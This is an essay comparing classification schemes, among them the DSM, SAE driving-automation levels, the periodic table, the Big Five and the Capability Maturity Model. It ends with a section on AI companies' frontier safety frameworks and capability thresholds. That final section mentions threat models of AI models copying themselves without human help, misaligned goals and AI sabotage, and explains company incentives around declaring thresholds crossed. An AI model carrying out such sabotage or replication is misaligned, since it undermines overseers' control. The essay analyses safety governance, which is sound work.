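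Insel's more serious complaint was that scientists had been rejecting biological markers because the markers didn't match DSM categories. In the announcement, which The Health Care Blog reprinted as *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), he compared this to giving up on electrocardiograms because many patients with chest pain have normal ones. Researchers were using the categories to judge evidence that might have corrected them. *What kind of science for psychiatry?* describes a related effect of funding. Studies framed in DSM terms produce evidence about DSM categories, which makes those categories seem more solid and alternatives harder to develop.

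Within weeks, Insel himself and the APA's president-elect, Jeffrey Lieberman, replied with a joint statement calling DSM-5 and the NIMH's alternative "complementary, not competing", as quoted in Dx Revision Watch's *NIMH Director issues joint statement with APA President-elect on DSM's validity*. The alternative, the Research Domain Criteria, was a framework for collecting data across the existing diagnoses, begun in 2009 (Cuthbert and Insel, 2013). Clinicians could not have used it to fill in forms, and Insel and Lieberman expected it to take years to produce results. The following year Insel said that the DSM and the ICD would "continue to be the basis of clinical care", as Psychiatric News reported in *Insel Looks to Transformation of Diagnostics, Therapeutics*.

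Clinicians need a common language, and Insel, who had trained before DSM-III, said he could attest to its value. Any scheme that everyone used would provide one, but in practice the need for a common language favours the scheme already in place, however good or bad it is.

The manual has survived partly because of codification and partly because nobody had a finished replacement. The American Psychiatric Association has now proposed one. Its January 2026 *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* describes a manual with four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and features that cut across diagnoses. "Statistical" in the title would become "Scientific". WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the new manual will be an online "living document", with no strict timeline.

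### Classifications as infrastructure

The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined this kind of dependence in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which includes a long study of the ICD. They treated classifications as infrastructure, like pipes or railway gauges. People build new infrastructure on what already exists, so it inherits the limits of the old. Newcomers learn it when they join a group, and hardly anyone notices it until it breaks.

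Most of this fits the DSM closely. Medical students learned its criteria for their exams, and billing software, research databases and drug labels were then built around its names. Bowker and Star also described "convergence", in which people rearrange the world until it matches the classification. When a clinic opens a depression unit, fills it with patients who meet the criteria and treats them with drugs approved for depression, the category becomes more real in practice, whether or not it corresponds to one illness.

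Their theory comes from detailed case studies and gives no way to predict how long a particular scheme will last. DSM-III is a good reason not to treat it as a law. DSM-III replaced much of an official classification, and textbooks had adopted the new one within two years. The title and the publisher stayed the same, so an insurer or a university whose rules referred to "the DSM" didn't have to rewrite them. Replacing the contents of a codified scheme seems to be much easier than replacing the scheme itself, which leaves its owner with a lot of power.

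### Levels of automation

Psychiatrists at least tried to measure how well their categories worked, but the levels engineers use for automation became official without a comparable trial. A warning early in their history had little effect outside the organisation that received it.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT working on undersea robots, listed ten ways in which a person and a computer could share a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

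Over the following decades, the US military turned lists like this into development plans. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. The Board traced most of the plans to popular versions of Sheridan's work. Sheridan had provided terms for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment in a mission, but readers took the levels for steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle would operate at only one of them.

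The Board had two main objections. The first was that a drone can be on several levels at once, because it can navigate by itself while a person interprets its camera images, and the mix changes during a flight. The second was that the levels led designers to focus on the computer, when the result depended on how well the computer and its operator worked together. The Board thought this had produced brittle machines that needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings. That judgement came from its review of military studies and projects, so it is more informed opinion than measurement, but the first objection is a matter of logic.

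Eighteen months later SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, published six levels of driving automation. The current version is its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
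| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready |
| 4. High | System | System | System |
| 5. Full | System | System | System, wherever an ordinary driver could drive |

International carmakers' associations and the standards body ISO adopted the levels too. Because the US Department of Transportation used them in its federal policy on automated vehicles, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking called J3016 the "de facto global standard."

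### What SAE claims for its levels

SAE claims much less for the levels than most people who use them do. Its 2014 summary, *Automated Driving*, described them as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". SAE presents J3016 as a convention that imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about performance, so failing to meet the definition of Level 4 doesn't make a feature unsafe.

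No one measures the levels either. According to J3016, no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer intended. A Level 5 system that encounters a road it can't handle is still Level 5. Someone who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still its "fallback-ready user". These rules make sense for describing who is supposed to do what, but they mean that no crash or failed test can by itself show that a level is wrong.

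SAE's levels are ordered by the person's share of the driving, which shrinks from Level 0 to Level 5. They don't rank how sophisticated or safe the car is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, for example, have been at Level 4 for decades, because J3016 combines in one number how much the system does and how varied its operating conditions are. SAE says the levels are nominal and don't rank merit, sophistication or order of deployment, yet it numbers them in sequence, and J3016 lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among SAE's improvements on an earlier scheme.

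Critics think the numbers mislead people anyway. A critique on the site Technology and Society objects that they imply "progress means more autonomy" and do little to help the public judge what automation is good for. Carmakers have also advertised a "Level 2-Plus", which the definitions rule out. The head of the J3016 committee protested in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there are "no in-betweens".

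The more serious worry is that drivers will stop watching the road. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, all of which require the driver to supervise. Fifty-three per cent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42% with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The survey didn't test whether people knew their system's level, so it can't show that the numbering caused the confusion. But users of Level 2 systems evidently differ widely in what they think their cars can do, even though the levels were meant mainly for clear communication. A direct test would give some drivers the level, others a plain sentence about their duties and a third group nothing, and then record how long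 each driver looked away from the road.

Regulators face a different difficulty. California's rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3. In 2020 Tesla told the state's regulator that its "Full Self-Driving" feature was at Level 2, which kept it outside those rules. This was consistent with J3016, since Tesla did require drivers to supervise. But a description of design intent had become a legal boundary, and the company on one side of it had supplied the description. (Some AI laws that draw on companies' own safety frameworks raise a similar problem.)

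The head of the committee defended J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, as a convention that "could be other than it is" but was at least comprehensive and coherent. She added that people needed its vocabulary even to argue about it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, a 2024 SAE report, supports her point, crediting the levels with establishing common terms that let the field learn. Although J3016 imposes no requirements, other SAE groups now write their own definitions to be consistent with it, and SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) compares it to a constitution.

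### Why organisations copy one another

Infrastructure explains why a scheme stays in use. To explain why so many organisations end up with the same one, sociologists often turn to *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), in which Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field often become alike without any evidence that the shared practice works better. They described three pressures that cause this. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as governments and funders. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members have had the same training. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations that don't know what works to copy ones that seem to know.

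A hospital that needs payment from an insurer is under coercive pressure to use DSM diagnoses, and its doctors would probably use them anyway because they learned them for their exams. Copying is easier to see in SAE's levels of driving automation, because SAE documented it. Its task force took most of its levels from a German federal research institute, and said that its principle was to start with "what has already been done" and change only what was necessary. The carmakers' international association then adopted the German levels and aligned them with SAE's. The American road safety agency replaced its own five-level scheme with SAE's six levels. Researchers have since proposed autonomy levels for AI agents.

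DiMaggio and Powell's theory doesn't imply that any of this was a mistake. A standard is more useful the more people share it, so a regulator might copy SAE's levels simply because others use them. The theory is also hard to test, because an organisation that copies out of uncertainty and one that copies for convenience end up with identical documents. One could look at what each did beforehand. An agency that chose on the merits would have compared the levels with some alternative, such as the Defense Science Board's, which describes how tasks are divided between the person and the computer and how that division changes during a mission.

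The Pentagon could follow the Board's advice more easily than a car regulator could have, because the levels were mostly in its own plans and it didn't need an insurer or a foreign government to agree to the change. By 2015 Bornstein, who led the Pentagon's group on autonomy, was opening his briefing *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* with the Board's framework.

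## Classifications that passed tests, and how to tell them apart

Most of the schemes described so far did badly when researchers tested them, and they have similar histories. Someone simplified an idea, consultants or publishers sold it, organisations copied one another, and officials wrote it into their rules. Good schemes can have the same history, so it isn't enough to conclude that a scheme is probably wrong. Textbooks simplify the periodic table, publishers sell it on posters, and chemistry exams require it.

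Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what is missing from an argument based only on failures:

odds that a scheme is bad, given some feature = odds beforehand × (share of bad schemes with the feature / share of good schemes with it)

Suppose half of all schemes are bad, and consultants sell 80% of the bad ones. If they also sell 80% of the good ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and learning that consultants sell a scheme leaves the chance that it is bad at 50%. If they sell only 40% of the good ones, the ratio is 2, and that chance rises to 67%. We can estimate only the first rate from a collection of failures, so we also need schemes that passed their tests to estimate the second.

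### The periodic table

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements, a little over sixty of them, by atomic weight, so that similar elements recurred at regular intervals. He left gaps where the pattern required an element that nobody had found. His first published table had question marks at weights 45, 68 and 70, and chemists later discovered scandium (44.6), gallium (69.2) and germanium (about 72). By 1871 he had described the missing elements in some detail. This is how he did with germanium, which Clemens Winkler isolated in 1886:

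| Property | Mendeleev's prediction | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.6 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Density of its oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Boiling point of its chloride | under 100 °C | 86.5 °C |
| Density of its chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.88 |

Solid elements range in density from about 0.5 to more than 22, so he had plenty of room to be wrong.

Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, found little support for the popular story that chemists ignored the table until these predictions came true. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, after the discovery of gallium and scandium. But he shared it with Lothar Meyer, who had predicted no new elements, and the citation doesn't mention any. Scerri and Worrall think chemists were at least as impressed by how well the table organised what they already knew, and later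 by how it accommodated argon.

They also question why the date of a discovery should matter. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium, didn't know of Mendeleev's prediction and might just as well have found the element in 1868. It would be strange if gallium supported the table less had he done so. On this view, old data can test a scheme if nobody used them to build it.

Mendeleev also made many predictions that failed, perhaps more than succeeded, depending on how one counts. Scerri and Worrall call his reputation for consistent success a classic case of selection bias. In 1904, he predicted an element much lighter than hydrogen, which he named newtonium and believed was the material that carries light. He had compared the weights of four noble gases, leaving out neon, and the ratios grew as the gases got lighter: 1.56 for xenon to krypton, 2.15 for krypton to argon and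 9.5 for argon to helium. He guessed that the next ratio would be 23.6, which gave newtonium a weight of 4 / 23.6 = 0.17. No such element exists. He had extended the pattern past the end of the table, whereas his famous successes filled gaps between known elements.

Chemists also had a simpler, older method based on "triads", sets of three similar elements in which the middle one is roughly halfway between the others. *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions* presents evidence that de Boisbaudran and Per Teodor Cleve had used triads to predict gallium and scandium, which would mean that these two discoveries didn't favour the table over the older method. It considers germanium a more independent success, along with Mendeleev's correction of uranium's atomic weight from 120 to 240. Germanium's weight is a weaker example, because the average of silicon (28) and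 tin (118) is 73, about as close to the true value as Mendeleev's prediction. Uranium is a better example, because Mendeleev could see that the accepted weight was wrong only by fitting every element into the table at once.

### The five-factor model of personality

The five-factor model describes people by their scores on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. These five traits came mostly from data, whereas the Myers-Briggs scales started from Jung's theory. *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* describes two lines of work behind the model. Some psychologists assumed that people have words for the differences that matter to them, and analysed the vocabulary of personality in many languages. Others applied factor analysis to existing questionnaires and found three broad dimensions, then later added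 two more.

The scores modestly predict how well people do at work and in their studies. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022) combined 54 meta-analyses covering more than half a million people. Conscientiousness had the strongest correlation with performance, at 0.19 overall, 0.20 for jobs and 0.28 for academic work. The other four traits had overall correlations of 0.10 to 0.13 in size, and neuroticism's was negative. Extraversion correlated 0.14 with job performance but had practically no relation to academic performance.

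The formula used earlier for Myers-Briggs letters shows how small these effects are. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the more conscientious half of a workforce has a 1/2 + arcsin(0.20)/π = 56% chance of being in the better-performing half, compared with 50% by chance. An employer choosing among thousands of applicants might benefit from that difference, but it is little help in judging any one of them.

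Even 0.20 may be too high. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed 113 correlations that averaged 0.16. Those from journal articles averaged 0.19 and the rest 0.12, apparently because small effects often went unpublished. They concluded that the literature overestimated the correlation by around 30%. Their data also show how rarely researchers forecast anything in the strict sense. In 105 of the 113 samples, they measured personality and performance at about the same time. Only six samples came from studies that measured personality first and waited. (Those six averaged 0.25, which is encouraging, but six is not many.)

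The model has held up better than much of psychology when researchers repeated old studies. *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* retested 78 published links between the five traits and life outcomes, with the analyses fixed in advance and typically about 1,500 participants. Of these attempts, 87% gave a significant result in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals. The new data came from online panels of people describing themselves at a single time, as Soto, who ran the project, acknowledged in the Association for Psychological Science's *New replicability project bolsters research correlating personality traits and life outcomes*. His follow-up, *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?*, found that most of the links held across gender, age and ethnicity, but that many became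 much weaker after allowing for the overlap between traits. Conscientiousness seems to remain a useful predictor after that correction, at least among students. *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association* (Dang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) allowed for the overlap in 84 studies of university students and found that conscientiousness was still the strongest predictor of academic performance.

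Critics have a stronger case against the number five, and against the claim that the structure is universal. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, gave a translated questionnaire to 632 Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. They found two main factors instead of five, and the five-factor model fitted no better among those who had been to school. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (2019) reports that in face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, the usual questions generally failed to measure the intended traits. The questions or the interviews could be at fault rather than the model. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* cites a large study in which the five factors generally reappeared across countries, though the openness questions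 worked less well in parts of Asia and Africa.

Other researchers would divide personality more finely or more coarsely. The rival HEXACO model has six factors, and Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Nuanced HEXACO*, note that single questions often predict life outcomes beyond what the broad factors predict. *Machine‐Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality* extracts only two factors from five-factor questionnaires. *If Gordon Allport was right* makes a more basic objection, that traits found by factor analysis describe an abstract average person and not individuals. None of this undoes the correlations with work and study, but it suggests that five is a convenient number of scores to report and may not be a fact about human nature.

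### The Capability Maturity Model

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) resembles the failed schemes more closely, since it is a stage model that many managers adopted. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published it in the early 1990s to rate how well organisations manage software development. At level 1, people improvise. At level 2, they use the same procedures throughout the organisation. Level 3 adds written standards and mandatory training, and levels 4 and 5 add measurement and continuous improvement.

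Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter report the most detailed test in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2011). They followed one company for twenty years as it wrote a 7.7-million-line inventory system for a customer and rose from level 1 to level 5. Teams from outside the site assessed the level. The company and the customer checked each other's records of 7,545 defects and agreed on procedures for deciding which were severe. A defect was severe if it crashed the program or broke an important function.

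As the level rose, a smaller share of the defects were severe. The benefit depended heavily on the project, as these estimates for defects found before the customer accepted the software show:

| Type of project | Severe defects at level 1 | Severe defects at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |

Small projects and those with unclear requirements also gained little. For defects that users found later, the overall effect was stronger, and unclear requirements no longer made a significant difference.

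An earlier study, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), also found savings. It examined 30 products that one company developed over 12 years. Products developed with better processes had fewer defects, and a 1% increase in quality was associated with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort. Quality improved by less with each successive initiative.

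The 2011 study's main weakness is that it covers a single company, which may have improved for other reasons over twenty years. Harter and colleagues checked team size, experience and turnover and found that none had a significant effect. The company also slipped from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year, which helps a little to separate the effect of the level from the passage of time. But a company that reached level 5 is probably not typical of those that tried. At Hewlett-Packard, a different improvement programme cut the density of defects by a factor of six in nine years, but critical and serious defects by a factor of only two and a half, so severe defects probably became a larger share of the total.

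Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects in four organisations. They found that most of the factors thought to influence effort, quality and development time mattered less in these projects. However, all 37 were at level 5, so the study had no lower-level projects to compare them with.

These studies also don't show that software organisations come in five kinds. The 2011 analysis treated the level as a number, so a project that spent half its time at level 2 and half at level 3 scored 2.5. This assumes that the levels are equally spaced, which the diminishing returns in the 1998 study give reason to doubt. There is decent evidence that more disciplined development goes with fewer severe failures on big, complicated projects, but much less evidence that an organisation needs to move through these particular levels.

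### Six questions

Some features that look suspicious turn out to be common to good and bad schemes. The CMM had paying customers and certified assessors, and chemists took the periodic table seriously before anyone had found the missing elements. The following questions do better at separating the two groups, roughly in order of how much the answers count:

1. **Could the scheme have failed?** Someone should be able to name a result that would count against it, and the people who classify the cases shouldn't also decide the outcome. Germanium could have had a density of 12.
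2. **Did it change when evidence came in?** Bad schemes change too, so it matters what the change led to. Argon had no place in Mendeleev's table, and chemists added a column for it. William Ramsay then found three more gases that belonged there. Nolan added two stages to his model after its forecast failed, which mainly protected it from the failure.
3. **Does it beat a simpler alternative?** The comparison might be with triads, a single score or a plain checklist. A scheme can predict well and still add nothing to what people could have predicted without it.
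4. **Did tests precede or follow adoption?** Late tests can be as rigorous as early ones, but by then more people depend on the scheme and a bad result is easier to ignore.
5. **Who paid for the tests?** An owner's money isn't proof of bias. The Educational Testing Service published the Myers-Briggs test, and its own researchers produced some of the most damaging evidence against it. Still, results are more convincing when someone with nothing to sell has repeated them.
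6. **Can users leave?** If they can't, the scheme's popularity is poor evidence that it works. This question is about how to read the popularity, since a compulsory scheme may be perfectly sound.

These six questions come from a handful of well-documented cases, so they need testing too. A researcher could describe several dozen schemes as they stood before the decisive studies, remove the names, and see whether people who answer the questions can predict which schemes passed.

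The CMM and Nolan's model make a useful pair for trying the list out, because both rank organisations by how well they manage computing.

| Question | CMM | Nolan's stages |
|---|---|---|
| Could it have failed? | Yes; severe defects might not have become rarer | At first; the later stages had no firm boundaries |
| Did it change with evidence? | A revised model replaced it in 2002, not clearly because of test results | Yes, but mainly to absorb a failed forecast |
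| Does it beat a simpler alternative? | Not shown | No; some budgets simply grew in a straight line |
| Tests before adoption? | Mostly after | Mostly after |
| Who tested it? | University researchers, some at the university that houses the model's publisher | Nolan and his firm claimed support; outside researchers mostly found problems |
| Can users leave? | Not easily, if customers require a rating | Yes |

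The first question accounts for most of the difference between the two models, so simply counting good answers makes them look closer than they should. For the CMM, assessors rated a software company's processes and other people recorded what went wrong with its software, so the two sets of records could have disagreed. Nolan classified companies largely by whether they fit his descriptions of the stages. His model does better on the last question, and timing doesn't separate the two. The CMM's weakest answer is to the third question, because a company might get most of the benefit from careful design reviews and testing without paying anyone to certify its level.

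## Danger levels and capability thresholds at AI companies

Twelve AI companies have published policies that link dangerous abilities in their models to the safeguards they promise to use. The policies have various names, but people usually call them frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and built it around a ranked set of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Over the next two and a half years, other companies and then legislators adopted the idea of a framework, while Anthropic dropped most of the levels.

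### From a threat to a safeguard

A company writing a framework starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI model to cause a catastrophe, or how the model could cause one by itself. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat would require stronger safeguards. Evaluations, meaning tests and expert judgements of what a model can do, are supposed to show whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must put those safeguards in place.

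Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, spelled out each step. One threat it covered was that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to build weapons of mass destruction. The corresponding threshold was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross this threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

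Anthropic routinely ran quick checks, and ran a full set of tests whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. "Notably" meant four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. A model past the capability threshold needed two kinds of ASL-3 safeguards, one to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and another to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic would then check whether the model needed ASL-4 safeguards.

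Anthropic's most important rule was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. This is sensible for a model near the line, which could land on either side by chance, like a person near the middle of a Myers-Briggs scale. But it also means that a model's safeguards don't show how dangerous it is. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it has used them as a precaution for models that may not have crossed the threshold.

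### What biosafety levels classify

Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on American biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4 and describe laboratory precautions. At level 1, people work on an open bench. At level 4, used for viruses such as Ebola, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in a sealed cabinet. A separate scale of risk groups ranks the microbes themselves, mainly by how ill they make people and whether a treatment exists.

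The two scales often match, but they don't have to, because the danger also depends on the work. A laboratory can test a patient's blood for HIV at level 2, while growing the virus in large quantities requires level 3.

Biosafety levels rest on evidence and expert judgement. Surveys of infected laboratory workers showed which microbes and procedures were hazardous, and engineers can measure directly whether a filter or a cabinet works. It's much harder to show that the level 3 precautions as a whole protect people better than the level 2 precautions. Laboratories report infections inconsistently, and nobody has a good count of the hours people work at each level, so infection rates are hard to calculate. Even accurate rates could mislead, because level 3 laboratories handle more dangerous microbes. In the 2020 edition of its laboratory manual, the World Health Organization stopped tying each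 risk group to a fixed level and asked laboratories to choose precautions by assessing the work.

Anthropic borrowed from a scheme that was plausible and partly tested, but the scheme's users were about to loosen it or had already done so. AI companies also have a harder job than laboratories, because a microbiologist classifying a familiar virus can look up decades of infections, while an AI company has to classify a model before the public has used it.

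### How AI Safety Levels changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, whereas laboratories classify a virus separately from the room where it is handled. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited extent. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

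According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic restricted "ASL" to safeguards in October 2024 and introduced "capability threshold" for what models can do, so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad classes of model. This brought the levels closer to the laboratory scheme, which had always kept safeguards separate from hazards.

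The same update downgraded one of the original triggers, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Reaching that threshold would now prompt more tests instead of ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but now believed this one was too low to justify ASL-3.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. It gave as its reason that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The thresholds in version 2.2 show the problem:

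| Threshold | What the model could do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to build and use a weapon | ASL-3 against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately funded state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 against both, not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 against theft, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
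| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 against theft |

The threshold and security level numbers don't match, since AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3 security. Weapons and AI research each have two thresholds, and a model can be below both, between them or past both in each area. That makes nine possible combinations, which a single scale with three levels can't represent separately. A model that could help build weapons but not do AI research would need different safeguards from one with the opposite abilities. The Defense Science Board had made much the same objection to levels of autonomy for drones.

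By early 2026 Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

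The thresholds for AI research caused similar trouble. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained AI R&D-4. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that its replacement was the old AI R&D-5, which is much further off.

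Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed AI R&D-4, so the timing may be less convenient than it looks. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for AI systems relied on so heavily that they could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic stopped trying to define future tiers. It now considers it "overly rigid" to list the controls that more capable models will need, and prefers to state what a developer should have to argue convincingly, for example that the model won't make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for precautions it already takes. The World Health Organization had made a similar change for laboratories, moving from fixed levels towards judging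 each case.

### One risk at three companies

Frameworks at different companies look alike from a distance, and the details matter most when two companies seem to be tracking the same danger. All three of the best-known frameworks have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, on the theory that progress could then outrun everyone's ability to keep it safe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote the thresholds from OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025, which can be set beside Anthropic's of July 2026:

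| Company | What counts as crossing | Speed-up | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | 2 times | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and a published risk report with outside review |
| OpenAI | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 5 times | To halt further development |
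| Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates progress compared with "historical rates" | Not stated | Recommends much stronger security |

If AI tripled the pace of progress, so that a new generation of models took four months instead of twelve, that would probably cross Anthropic's threshold. It wouldn't cross OpenAI's, which would require a new generation every 2.4 months. Nobody outside Google DeepMind could say whether it would cross that company's threshold, because the company removed the figure from its framework. The previous version gave "2x" the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

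Even a numerical threshold needs a lot of interpretation. Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A year at double speed would therefore need 81-fold growth, which doubling every researcher's productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve.

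In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress doesn't count, even if AI is all that keeps it steady. If progress would otherwise have slowed to a third of its old pace, and AI tools tripled it back to that pace, the threshold wouldn't be crossed. Anthropic had now rewritten the new threshold twice in five months, and it admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Excluding steady progress is defensible, since Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But a reader who knew only that AI was doing most of the work at a company would probably guess wrong about whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

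AI companies differ on how severe harm must be to count as catastrophic. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two companies could therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree on whether the harm it could cause would be catastrophic.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

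Unlike the psychiatric manual and the Myers-Briggs test, AI risk frameworks have the weakness that the organisation classifying a model also bears the consequences. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for version 3.0 of its policy. Under the old policy, crossing a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause in development, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

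A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a company isn't sure whether its model is past a threshold. Declaring it crossed is worth the cost, from the company's point of view, only if

chance that the model is dangerous × company's share of the loss × loss the safeguards would prevent > cost of the safeguards

Suppose a company that declares a capability threshold crossed must adopt safeguards that cost $100 million, and that these would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion if the model is dangerous. Society benefits from the safeguards if the chance of danger is above 1% ($100 million / $10 billion). If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, it gains from declaring the threshold crossed only if the chance is above 10%. If the declaration instead leads to a long delay that costs $2 billion, society benefits if the chance is above 20%. The company would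 lose money even if it were certain the model was dangerous, because the delay would cost it $2 billion and save it only $1 billion.

These numbers are invented, and companies don't decide by calculation alone. Their staff may care about the danger for its own sake, and a scandal would increase the company's share of the loss. Anthropic did adopt ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure they were necessary. But it also found the cost reasonable, so that case doesn't show what it would have done if the safeguards had been ruinously expensive.

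Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. The company had released Grok 4 the month before, and the model's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them for that reason, but people who rely on a framework need to know that a company can remove a threshold after its model has crossed it.

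One remedy is to reduce what a company loses by admitting that a model is dangerous. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It promised regular Risk Reports instead, in which it is supposed to admit when it thinks a model poses serious risks, even if it goes ahead. This lowers the right-hand side of the formula, but it also removes much of the protection, because a declaration prevents no harm if the company doesn't act on it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worry that a report of unacceptable risk will attract far less attention than a pause would have.

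The other remedy is to have someone outside the company classify the model. The software companies in the Capability Maturity Model study had outside assessors, who had no reason to fear an unfavourable result. Anthropic promises outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to use such organisations would help create them.

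### From one company's policy into law

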